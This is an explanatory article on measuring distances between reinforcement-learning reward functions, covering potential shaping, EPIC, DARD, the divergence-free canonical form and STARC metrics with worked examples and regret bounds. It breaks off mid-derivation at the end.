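# A General Framework for Reward Function Distances (Jenner, Skalse and Gleave, 2022)

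## Why reward functions are hard to compare, and the first distances (1999 to early 2022)

In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* (2022), Erik Jenner, Joar Skalse and Adam Gleave defined a general class of distances between reward functions, the scoring rules used to train reinforcement learning systems. An earlier distance, EPIC, is a special case of this class. They presented the paper at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on machine learning safety.

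### Rewards, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule T, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and the reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition.

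A policy specifies, for each state, the probability of taking each action. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.5, each step of delay halves how much a reward counts. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and a reward function's policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by expected return.

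The rules of a board game supply the reward, but for most practical tasks nobody can write it down. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images usually requires a learned reward. Researchers therefore fit a reward function to data, such as demonstrations of the task or people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The result is often a neural network, and they can't tell from its weights whether it rewards the right things. On a benchmark, they can compare it with the true reward, or at least with a proxy fitted to a much larger data set, but they need a way to measure how far apart the two functions are.

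Before 2020, researchers usually evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and object that it can reject a good reward, if the training algorithm happens to do badly on it, and accept a bad one. Suppose the agent can reach three places, X, Y and Z, and the user prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward is highest at X, then Z, then Y. The trained agent goes to X, so the mistake doesn't show. If X later becomes unreachable, the same reward leads the agent to Z, the user's last choice. Comparing the two reward functions directly would have exposed the mistake without any training, but that requires a suitable distance between reward functions, and the obvious ones fail.

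### Potential shaping

Reward functions are hard to compare because very different-looking ones can lead to the same behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every return by 100, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a less obvious transformation in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, where they studied when a designer can safely add extra rewards to guide a learner.

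Carelessly added rewards can make an agent learn the wrong behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalised for driving away, so it drove in circles around its starting point. Klassen simplifies the problem to a row of states in which each step has a reward of −1 and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, and without discounting the agent can collect this forever by going back and forth. Subtracting the bonus of 3 on the step back fixes this.

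Potential shaping is the general form of this cure. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and adds the discounted difference in potential to every reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see the effect on the return, add up the extra terms along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with the matching term from the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so the expected return of every policy changes by the same constant. Potential shaping therefore preserves the whole ordering of policies by return, not just the best policy,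 as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note.

Adding a constant c to all rewards is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment's transitions, any transformation of the reward other than positive rescaling and potential shaping can yield suboptimal policies in some environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping, since such a pair has the same optimal policies whatever the transition rule and the starting states.

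### A two-state example

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions, one leading to each state. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent earns 1 whenever it moves to B or stays there. If AB denotes the transition from A to B, the reward function over the transitions AA, AB, BA and BB is R = (0, 1, 0, 1).

Shaping R with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 adds nothing to the reward for AA, 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5 to that for AB, 0 − 10 = −10 to that for BA, and 5 − 10 = −5 to that for BB. The shaped reward is (0, 6, −10, −4). It looks nothing like R, and it even penalizes staying in B, but staying is still the best choice for an agent there. An agent that starts in B and stays forever has a return of 2 under R and −8 under the shaped reward. One that moves to A and remains there has returns of 0 and −10. Shaping lowers both returns by Φ(B) = 10, so staying is better by 2 under either reward.

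The most familiar way to compare two lists of numbers is the L2 or Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Here it gives the wrong verdict:

| Reward function | AA | AB | BA | BB | L2 distance from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R with shaping | 0 | 6 | −10 | −4 | 12.25 |
| −R | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2.83 |

The opposite reward −R reverses the ranking of all policies, but its distance from R is less than a quarter of the shaped version's. Increasing Φ(B) can make the shaped version arbitrarily far from R. Scaling rewards down can also make opposite rewards close, so 0.01R and −0.01R are only 0.028 apart even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

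A useful distance must be zero between R and its shaped version. A metric in the mathematical sense cannot satisfy this, because it allows distance zero only between an object and itself. A pseudometric drops that restriction but keeps the other properties of a metric: the distance from any object to itself is zero, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and the triangle inequality holds, so going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly.

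The triangle inequality helps when the true reward takes a lot of resources to evaluate. Gleave and colleagues suggest obtaining a single proxy reward within some small distance ε of the true reward and comparing every learned reward with the proxy. If a learned reward is 0.10 from the proxy and the proxy is 0.05 from the true reward, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

### EPIC

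Gleave and colleagues designed a distance to meet these requirements, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). They believed it was the first method for evaluating reward functions quantitatively without training a policy. It handles shaping in one stage and scale in another.

The first stage is canonicalization: it replaces each reward function with one fixed representative of all the functions that differ from it only by shaping. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, describe this as an easy general route to a distance that ignores shaping, since any ordinary distance will do once both rewards are in canonical form. EPIC's canonical form is

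C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, S′) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S, U, S′)]

Here E is the average over a random action U and two random states, S and S′, drawn independently from the same distribution. Averaged this way, R(s, U, S′) is the average reward for leaving s, R(s′, U, S′) is the average reward for leaving s′, and R(S, U, S′) is the average reward over all starting states, actions and next states.

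The averages change with the potential, so they can be used to cancel it. Raising Φ(s) lowers the reward of every transition out of s by the same amount. R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s therefore fall equally, and subtracting the average from R(s, a, s′) removes the change. The second term cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant shift. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, explain that S and S′ must have the same distribution because shaping otherwise leaves a residue of γ times the difference between the average potentials of S and S′.

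In the example, with uniform distributions, the shaped reward (0, 6, −10, −4) has an average of 3 for leaving A, −7 for leaving B and −2 overall. The canonical value for AB is therefore 6 + 0.5 × (−7) − 3 − 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5. The same calculation for the other transitions gives the full canonical reward, (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The plain R = (0, 1, 0, 1), where all three averages are 0.5, has the same canonical reward. The canonical rewards for leaving A sum to zero, and so do those for leaving B. In conference slides, Gleave and colleagues characterise the canonical reward in general as the shaped and shifted version of R whose mean reward on leaving any state is zero.

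Canonicalization does nothing about scale. The canonical form of 10R is (−5, 5, −5, 5), still a long way from that of R in the L2 sense. The second stage therefore compares the canonical rewards by their Pearson correlation ρ, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together and that ignores positive rescaling and constant shifts. The Pearson distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

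which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect anticorrelation. R and its shaped version have identical canonical forms, so their EPIC distance is 0. The canonical form of −R is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), its correlation with that of R is −1, and it lies at distance 1, as far away as possible. Both stages are necessary. The Pearson distance between the raw lists (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 6, −10, −4) is 0.49, about halfway along the scale for two rewards that lead to identical behaviour.

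The correlation is computed over transitions from a coverage distribution, which the user supplies. In practice this distribution often comes from recorded behaviour, such as that of a random policy, and the state and action distributions for the canonical form come from the same recordings. If a state appears in neither the coverage distribution nor the state distribution, the reward there has no effect on the distance. Gleave and colleagues warn in their slides that narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it. They advise covering all plausible transitions broadly and leaving out the impossible ones.

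An appendix to the EPIC paper reformulates EPIC in a way that mattered for the later theory. The procedure canonicalizes each reward, divides the result by its norm (a measure of its size), and takes half the distance between the two normalized rewards. With the L2 norm and a coverage distribution under which the canonical rewards average to zero, this reproduces EPIC exactly. In the example, the canonical form of R becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1) after division and that of −R becomes (1, −1, 1, −1). They differ by 2 on every transition, so the root-mean-square difference is 2, and half of that is again 1. The reformulation shows that EPIC combines a canonical form, a norm and a distance, each of which could have been chosen differently.

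Gleave and colleagues also tried two simpler distances. One is based on the correlation between the total returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. Shaping does not affect it when every episode starts in the same state. When starting states are random, the returns also depend on the potentials of those states, and a suitable Φ can push the distance towards 0 or 1. The other is the distance from the second reward to the nearest reward equivalent to the first. It is not symmetric, and in one small undiscounted example it is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other. Computing it also requires a numerical search that may stop short of the minimum. In a task where a point moves along a line towards a target, with rewards that the researchers wrote by hand, the two methods gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58 between equivalent rewards, while EPIC's estimates stayed below 0.001.

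### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

A distance between reward functions is useful only if it relates to behaviour. The main theorem of Gleave and colleagues uses the EPIC distance to bound regret, the return an agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one. If an agent follows an optimal policy for the second reward function, its regret under the first is at most 16K/(1 − γ) times the size of the first reward times the EPIC distance, so the regret goes to zero as the distance does. The constant K measures how well the coverage distribution fits. It must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any transition is at least the probability that either reward's optimal policy makes that transition at any given time.

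The bound depends on the transition rule only through K, so it also applies to environments in which nobody has tested the reward. The rollout method provides no comparable bound. A small gridworld in the same paper shows why this is useful. Two of its reward functions have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips sideways, one of them makes it worth accepting a penalty of 1 for a detour that keeps away from a cliff with a penalty of 4, and the optimal policies differ. Watching a trained agent in the version without slips would suggest that the two rewards are equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

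The bound is numerically loose, though. In the two-state world, uniform coverage over all eight combinations of state, action and next state gives K = 8, and the factor comes to about 181. No policy there can have a regret above 2, so the bound adds no information until the distance falls below roughly 0.011. Restricting the coverage to the four possible transitions halves K and tightens the bound by the same factor. A large distance also does not imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues observe that no reward distance could guarantee a large regret in arbitrary environments, because in a world where the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same expected return and the regret is always zero.

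### DARD

EPIC's independence from the transition rule can cause problems for learned reward functions. Because S and S′ are drawn independently, the canonical form includes rewards for jumps between arbitrary pairs of states, whether or not any action could produce them. This is harmless for a reward function written as a formula, but a learned one is likely to return arbitrary values for transitions unlike any in its training data. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

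In the two-state world, such an error can distort the values of transitions where the learned reward is correct. Suppose B has no exit, so BA can never happen, and a learned reward is correct on AA, AB and BB but returns 100 on BA. Let the coverage distribution contain only the three possible transitions. The 100 still enters the average over transitions from B and the overall average, which distorts all three canonical values. They become −13, 13 and −37, where the true reward has −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.70, even though they agree on every transition that can occur.

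Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, as a remedy. It keeps the Pearson distance and changes the first stage:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, S″) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S′, U, S″)]

The random states now come from a model of the environment's transitions, and this model may be learned. S′ is a possible successor of s under the random action U, and S″ is a possible successor of s′. So if B has no exit, the average for leaving B never includes the transition BA.

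The potentials cancel here too. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The next two terms remove both parts but introduce γ²Φ(S″) and −γΦ(S′), which the last term cancels. To do this, the last term has to pair S′ with S″, but S″ is a successor of s′ and may be unreachable from S′. DARD therefore still evaluates some impossible transitions. *Calculus on MDPs* lists this as a defect, along with a more theoretical one. Wulfe and colleagues accept the mismatch, arguing that these transitions are much closer to realistic ones than EPIC's are and that the learned rewards in their experiments were fairly insensitive to it.

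The choice between the two distances depends largely on whether the environment will stay the same. Wulfe and colleagues concede that if nothing is known about the transitions, it may be justified to treat two rewards as different even when they differ only on impossible transitions, since a change in the environment could make those transitions possible. DARD ignores such differences, which suits physical settings, where the laws of motion are unlikely to change between training and use. It also needs nearby transitions to have clearly different rewards. In a robot simulation with very short time steps and a smooth reward, such as the negative distance to a goal, all the transitions the model proposes from a given state have nearly the same reward, so subtracting their averages leaves little except the noise in the learned reward function.

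## The two papers of 2022: a general class of distances and a better canonical form

Apart from rescaling, potential shaping is the only reward transformation that EPIC and DARD cancel. In their 2022 workshop paper, Jenner and colleagues objected that other relevant transformations are left out, that the design of both distances is ad hoc, and that both "suffer from serious pathologies in some settings". They designed their general class of distances to fix all three problems. Herke van Hoof co-wrote only the companion paper, *Calculus on MDPs*. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Jenner and Gleave also co-wrote, later gave full definitions and proofs for such a class.

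### What EPIC and DARD get wrong

The ad hoc design is easiest to see in DARD's formula, whose last term is there only to cancel any shaping left over from the other terms. This gives a reward and its shaped versions the same canonical form, but that form is not always a shaped version of the reward.

The transformation that both distances miss is next-state redistribution. It changes how reward is spread over the possible next states, while the expected reward for each state and action stays the same. In symbols, R₁ and R₂ differ by next-state redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

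E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

where S′ follows the environment's transition rule. An agent chooses its actions but not their outcomes, so the expected return of a policy depends only on these expected values, and redistribution leaves the policy ordering unchanged.

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions, x and y, and the next state is A or B with equal probability whatever the agent does. Under R₁, action x always earns 1 and y earns 0. Under R₂, action x earns 2 if the next state is A and 0 if it is B, and y again earns 0. Action x earns 1 on average under both rewards, so they rank all policies identically, but with uniform distributions their EPIC distance is 0.46. The DARD distance is also 0.46, because in this world DARD's transition model draws next states from the same uniform distribution that EPIC uses. Widening the gap between the two possible rewards for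 x under R₂, while keeping their average at 1, moves both distances towards 0.71, the value for two uncorrelated rewards.

Changing the reward on impossible transitions is also a form of redistribution, since those transitions have probability zero and so don't affect the expected value. Wulfe and colleagues tested this case in a simulated task where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting a set of bouncing balls. They compared the true reward with a second reward, which was a shaped version of the true one on possible transitions and random noise on all others. With transitions from a random policy, the EPIC distance was 0.64 and the DARD distance was 0. The noise did not harm training, as policies trained on the noisy reward had an average return of 12.2, against 12.0 for those trained on the shaped reward without noise.

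Skalse and colleagues cite a theorem by Skalse and Alessandro Abate that completes the list of harmless transformations. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by some combination of positive rescaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution. A distance that is zero in just these cases has to use the transition rule, because the rule determines what counts as redistribution. EPIC therefore cannot remove redistribution without becoming dependent on the environment. DARD already depends on the environment, so there is less justification for its failure to remove redistribution.

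DARD can also go wrong on impossible transitions, which it was designed to handle. Skalse and colleagues describe a world with three states in a cycle, where each state leads to the next whatever the agent does. Two reward functions are both 0 on every possible transition. On the impossible ones, the first function gives 1 for one action and 0 for the other, and the second does the reverse. Every policy gets 0 reward under both functions, so all policies tie under both. Yet with a discount factor of 0.9 and uniform coverage of all transitions, including the impossible ones, the DARD distance between the two functions is about 0.998, almost the maximum.

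This example is less damaging than it looks, because it relies on a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution, and their experiments used transitions generated by actual policies. If the coverage distribution in the cycle contains only possible transitions, both canonical forms are zero on all of them, so the correlation is undefined.

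A world with a fork in it avoids this objection. From a junction J, the agent moves to L or to R and then stays there forever. The true reward is 1 for moving to L and 0 for every other transition, and γ is 0.5. A learned reward agrees with it on every possible transition but returns 8 for the impossible jump from R to L. For the move from J to L, DARD's last term averages over pairs made up of a successor of J and a successor of L, and one of these pairs is the jump from R to L. The canonical value of the move is therefore

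1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × (0 + 8)/2 = −1.5

where the true reward has 0.5. The other canonical values are the same for both rewards: −0.5 for moving to R and 0 for staying in L or R. With equal weight on the four possible transitions, the DARD distance is 0.89, although the two rewards never disagree about anything that can happen.

The fork also shows that DARD's canonical form need not be equivalent to the original reward. Under the learned reward, going left is better by 1. Under its canonical form, going left has a reward of −1.5 and going right has a reward of −0.5, so going right is better. Skalse and colleagues trace the problem to the last term, which depends on s and s′ jointly, whereas potential shaping can only add a multiple of Φ(s′) and subtract Φ(s). They thought it unclear whether canonicalization always preserves the policy ordering, and the fork shows that it does not. They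 also note that canonicalizing a second time can change the result again. In the fork, it moves the value of going right from −0.5 to 0.5.

### Canonicalize, normalize, measure

Skalse and colleagues build their distances, which they call STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison), from three interchangeable parts.

The canonicalization function c must be linear. The canonical form c(R) may differ from R only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, which rules out DARD's behaviour at the fork. Two rewards must also have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by those two transformations.

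The next part is a norm n, which measures the size of the canonical reward. Dividing by it gives the standardized reward

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

unless c(R) is zero everywhere, in which case it stays zero. The last part is a metric m, and the distance between two rewards is m(s(R₁), s(R₂)). Any norm of the difference will do for m, and so will any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the angle between the two standardized rewards (with a separate rule for the zero reward).

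Linearity makes sense because shaping and redistribution both add something to the reward. If a reward function is a point in a space with one dimension per transition, everything these transformations can add forms a flat subspace through the origin. Canonicalization collapses that subspace to a point, and normalization then projects what remains onto the surface of a ball. In the three-state cycle, canonicalization collapses both rewards to zero. The recipe leaves the zero reward unchanged instead of dividing by its size, so the distance between them is 0.

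### EPIC as a special case

The normalized version of EPIC in Gleave and colleagues' appendix fits this recipe, with a weighted L2 norm as n and half the L2 distance as m. Skalse and colleagues give a short proof that it equals the Pearson version.

Let X and Y be the canonical forms of two rewards on a random transition. The proof needs both to average to zero. EPIC's canonical form consists of the reward itself, plus γ times an average reward, minus an average reward, minus γ times an average reward. If the random transition comes from the same state and action distributions as those averages, every term has the same mean, μ, up to its factor, and the total is μ + γμ − μ − γμ = 0. With zero means, the Pearson correlation simplifies to

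ρ = E[XY] / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖), where ‖X‖ = √E[X²]

Now scale both to unit length, x = X/‖X‖ and y = Y/‖Y‖. Then E[x²] and E[y²] are 1, E[xy] is ρ, and

‖x − y‖² = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy] = 2 − 2ρ

Half of ‖x − y‖ is therefore √((1 − ρ)/2), which is the EPIC distance.

The two-action gamble provides a check. On the transitions from x to A, x to B, y to A and y to B, the canonical forms are (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) for R₁ and (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) for R₂, whichever state the agent starts from. Scaled to a root-mean-square of 1, they become (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The root-mean-square difference between them is 0.92, and half of that is 0.46. ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two canonical rewards, so the EPIC distance is the sine of half that angle.

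The identity relies on the canonical rewards averaging to zero. They may not if the coverage distribution comes from recorded behaviour, because states and next states are then no longer independent, and the two formulas can give different numbers. For DARD, the mean may be nonzero even when states and next states are independent, and Skalse and colleagues consider it unclear whether DARD can be written in terms of norms.

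EPIC is not strictly a STARC metric, because its canonical form removes shaping but not redistribution. It belongs to the wider class of distances whose first step, the canonical form, may remove less. On this view, EPIC's faults lie in its canonical form, which can be replaced with a better one without changing the other two steps.

### Shaping as a gradient

*Calculus on MDPs*, from August 2022, supplies such a form. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave represent an environment as a transition graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each transition that might be possible, labelled with its action. On an ordinary graph, the gradient turns a function Φ on the nodes into a function on the arrows, namely the value at the head of the arrow minus the value at its tail. The three authors add the discount factor:

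(grad Φ)(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the potential shaping term. The return of a trajectory then corresponds to a line integral. The integral of a gradient along a path depends only on the path's endpoints, and the cancellation that makes shaping harmless is the discounted version of this fact.

The converse also holds. Suppose that under some bounded reward F, all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return, and define Φ(s) as minus that return. The first step from s to s′ earns F(s, a, s′) and the remaining steps contribute −γΦ(s′), so −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′). Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the gradient of Φ, so F is pure shaping.

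The paper also has a discounted version of the curl, which compares the returns of two-step routes with the same start and end. In the original two-state example, where γ is 0.5 and the agent earns 1 for arriving in B, going from A to A to B returns 0.5 and going from A to B to B returns 1.5, a difference of −1. Under the shaped reward (0, 6, −10, −4), the same routes return 3 and 4, and the difference is still −1 because shaping never changes it. If any two arrows out of the same state lead to states with a common successor, a reward is pure shaping exactly when all these differences are zero. One can then check whether two rewards differ only by shaping by subtracting one from the other and comparing two-step routes under the result.

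This framework strengthens the theorem of Ng and colleagues that potential shaping is the only additive change that is always safe. Their theorem assumes that nothing is known about the environment, so any state might lead to any other. Designers usually know more than that. In a gridworld, they may be unsure where the walls are or how often the agent slips, but they can be certain that the agent won't teleport across the grid. Ruling out environments with such knowledge might have made further changes safe.

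*Calculus on MDPs* shows that it often does not. The theorem still holds if the graph has what the paper calls distinguishing actions. This means that whenever a state has arrows to two different states, it has them under two different actions, so the agent can control which state comes next in at least one environment compatible with the graph. The proof takes two infinite trajectories from the same state and picks an environment in which the agent can follow either with certainty. If adding F to every reward is safe, adding it to the zero reward must leave all policies tied. The two trajectories then have the same return under F, so F is pure shaping by the converse above.

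The theorem is consistent with next-state redistribution being harmless. It concerns changes that are safe in every environment compatible with the graph, and redistribution is safe only for the transition probabilities it was designed for.

### The divergence-free form

To choose one representative among all shaped versions of a reward, the paper uses the divergence. At each state, this is the reward on outgoing transitions minus the discounted reward on incoming ones:

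(div R)(s) = [Σ w(t)R(t) over outgoing t − γ Σ w(t)R(t) over incoming t] / ν(s)

The user chooses the positive weights w(t) on transitions and ν(s) on states. With all weights equal to 1, the reward R = (0, 1, 0, 1) on the transitions AA, AB, BA and BB has divergence 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1 at A and 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 at B.

The formula follows from requiring that divergence relate to the gradient as it does in ordinary calculus. As a result, a reward has zero divergence everywhere exactly when it is orthogonal to every gradient, meaning that the weighted sum of the reward times the gradient over all transitions is zero. By the paper's decomposition theorem, every reward on a finite graph can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a divergence-free reward and a gradient. The divergence-free part is the reward's canonical form.

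To compute it, one looks for a potential whose gradient has the same divergence as R, which means solving one linear equation per state. In the example these are

−1.5Φ(A) + Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(A) − 1.5Φ(B) = 0

with the solution Φ(A) = −1.2 and Φ(B) = −0.8. The gradient of this potential is (0.6, 0.8, 0.2, 0.4), and subtracting it from R leaves (−0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.6).

The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths, 0.8 and 1.2, add up to R's squared length, 2. Every shaped version of R other than the canonical form is the same divergence-free part plus a nonzero gradient, so it is longer. The canonical form is therefore the unique shaped version with the smallest L2 norm.

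| Version of the same reward | AA | AB | BA | BB | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R with the earlier shaping | 0 | 6 | −10 | −4 | 152 |
| EPIC's canonical form | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Divergence-free form | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

EPIC's form balances only the rewards for leaving each state, while the divergence-free form also accounts for the rewards for entering it, which can change the measured distance. For example, if the other two steps stay the same, a reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else is at a distance of 0.29 from R with EPIC's form and 0.31 with the divergence-free form.

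A more useful consequence of the smallest norm is that two divergence-free forms are never further apart in L2 distance than the rewards they came from. This canonicalization therefore can't magnify the errors in a learned reward. EPIC's canonicalization can magnify them, as when it turns the last row of the table into the row above, which has a larger norm.

The divergence-free form also ignores impossible transitions, because they have no arrows in the graph and so need no reward value. At the fork, the learned reward and the true reward have the same canonical form, so their distance is 0. Unlike DARD's form, the divergence-free form is always a shaped version of the original reward. But computing it requires solving a system of equations with as many unknowns as there are states, whereas EPIC's form needs only averages, which are easy to estimate from samples. An appendix extends the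 theory to infinite state spaces under extra conditions, but it doesn't include a method for estimating the form from data. The result also depends on the weights, and a continuous space has no neutral choice of weights, because what counts as uniform depends on how one describes the states.

The divergence-free form removes next-state redistribution only on transitions left out of the graph. Every transition is possible in the two-action gamble, so with γ = 0.5 and equal weights, R₁ and R₂ are still 0.45 apart, hardly closer than under EPIC. Applying the same projection to a larger subspace fixes this. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any weighted L2 norm, exactly one canonicalization function picks the smallest reward among all those that differ only by shaping and redistribution. The gamble has eight combinations of state, action and next state, so its rewards form an eight-dimensional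 space. Shaping accounts for two dimensions and redistribution for four, and R₁ and R₂ are identical in the remaining two.

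## STARC: when a small distance guarantees low regret (2023 to 2025)

The class of distances in the 2022 workshop paper includes EPIC, so belonging to the class does not rule out EPIC's faults. The stricter STARC class, which Skalse and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, excludes EPIC because EPIC does not remove next-state redistribution. The stricter definition guarantees that every STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret.

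### Choosing the norm and the canonical form

A STARC metric combines a canonicalization function c, a norm n and a metric m. It divides only canonical rewards by n, so n needs to be a norm only on those. A useful choice of n is therefore the range of possible returns, max J − min J, where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. The range is not a norm on all rewards, because it is zero for any reward that consists purely of shaping, but the only canonical reward with a range of zero is the zero reward. Dividing by the range makes the expected returns of the best and worst policies differ by exactly 1.

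The canonicalization with the smallest L2 norm is convenient in proofs, but Skalse and colleagues found it too expensive to compute in their experiments. For practical use they propose Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The average is over next states S′ drawn from the environment's transition rule. V(s) is the expected return under R of an agent that starts in s and follows a policy π. This can be any policy, such as one that acts at random, as long as it is the same for every reward.

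The first term is the average reward for taking action a in state s. Averaging removes redistribution and any reward for impossible transitions. The other two terms are potential shaping with V as the potential. If R has been shaped with some Φ, each V(s) is lower by Φ(s), which cancels the shaping. The whole expression is the action's advantage, which measures how much the agent gains by taking a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

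In the first two-state world, with a random policy, V is 1 in both states under R = (0, 1, 0, 1). Under the shaped reward (0, 6, −10, −4), V is 1 in A and −9 in B. The canonical value of AB is 0.5 for both rewards, calculated as 1 − 1 + 0.5 × 1 for R and 6 − 1 + 0.5 × (−9) for the shaped reward. In the two-action gamble, both rewards become 0.5 for x and −0.5 for y, so the distance between them is 0, whereas EPIC gave a distance of 0.46.

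Every STARC metric is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Other distances depend on the choice of canonicalization, n and m. A common choice is the canonicalization with the smallest L2 norm, the L2 norm for n, and half the L2 distance for m. Opposite rankings are then at distance 1, and a reward that makes all policies tie is at distance 0.5 from any reward that does not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) puts orthogonal rewards at a distance of about 0.5, but the formula gives √2/2, or about 0.71. The difference matters when interpreting results because two rewards picked at random in a large environment are nearly orthogonal.

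### Soundness and completeness

Suppose R₁ is the true reward and R₂ is a learned one. If an agent switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ whose return under R₂ is at least as high, its return under R₁ may still fall. The worst-case regret is the largest such fall over all pairs of policies, divided by the range of returns under R₁. A value of 1 means that optimizing R₂ can take the agent from the best policy under R₁ to the worst.

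A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that

worst-case regret ≤ U × d(R₁, R₂)

for all pairs of rewards. It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that

worst-case regret ≥ L × d(R₁, R₂)

and if the distance is zero whenever both rewards make all policies tie. U and L may depend on the environment but not on the rewards. Soundness rules out pairs that are close together but dangerous to confuse, and completeness rules out pairs that are far apart but harmless to confuse. Skalse and colleagues proved that all STARC metrics have both properties.

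STARC's definition of regret is broader than the one in EPIC's original theorem, which compares only the optimal policies of the two rewards. Training rarely reaches an optimal policy, so a guarantee that covers any change of policy that doesn't lower the return under R₂ is more useful.

### Why both bounds hold

The reason is geometric. A policy's occupancy measure lists the expected number of times the policy makes each transition, with later times discounted. Multiplying each number by that transition's reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected return.

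In the first two-state world, with γ = 0.5 and the agent starting in A, an agent that stays in A has the occupancy measure (2, 0, 0, 0) over the transitions AA, AB, BA and BB, since 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. One that moves to B and stays there has (0, 1, 0, 1), and one that alternates has (0, 4/3, 2/3, 0). These three measures are the corners of a triangle, and randomized policies fill in the rest. In general, the occupancy measures form a polytope with (number of states) × (number of actions − 1) dimensions.

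The expected return is a linear function on this polytope, so each reward has a direction in which returns rise fastest. Only the part of the reward parallel to the polytope affects that direction. Shaping and redistribution change every policy's return by the same amount, so they are perpendicular to the polytope. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that projecting each reward onto the directions parallel to the polytope is a valid canonicalization. It is the canonicalization with the smallest L2 norm. For R, it gives (−0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.6), the divergence-free form from the 2022 paper.

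Let r₁ and r₂ be the projected rewards scaled to length 1, and θ the angle between them. A switch of policy is a step v from one point of the polytope to another. If the step does not lower the return under r₂, then r₂·v ≥ 0, and the loss under r₁ is

−r₁·v = (r₂ − r₁)·v − r₂·v ≤ ‖r₁ − r₂‖ × D

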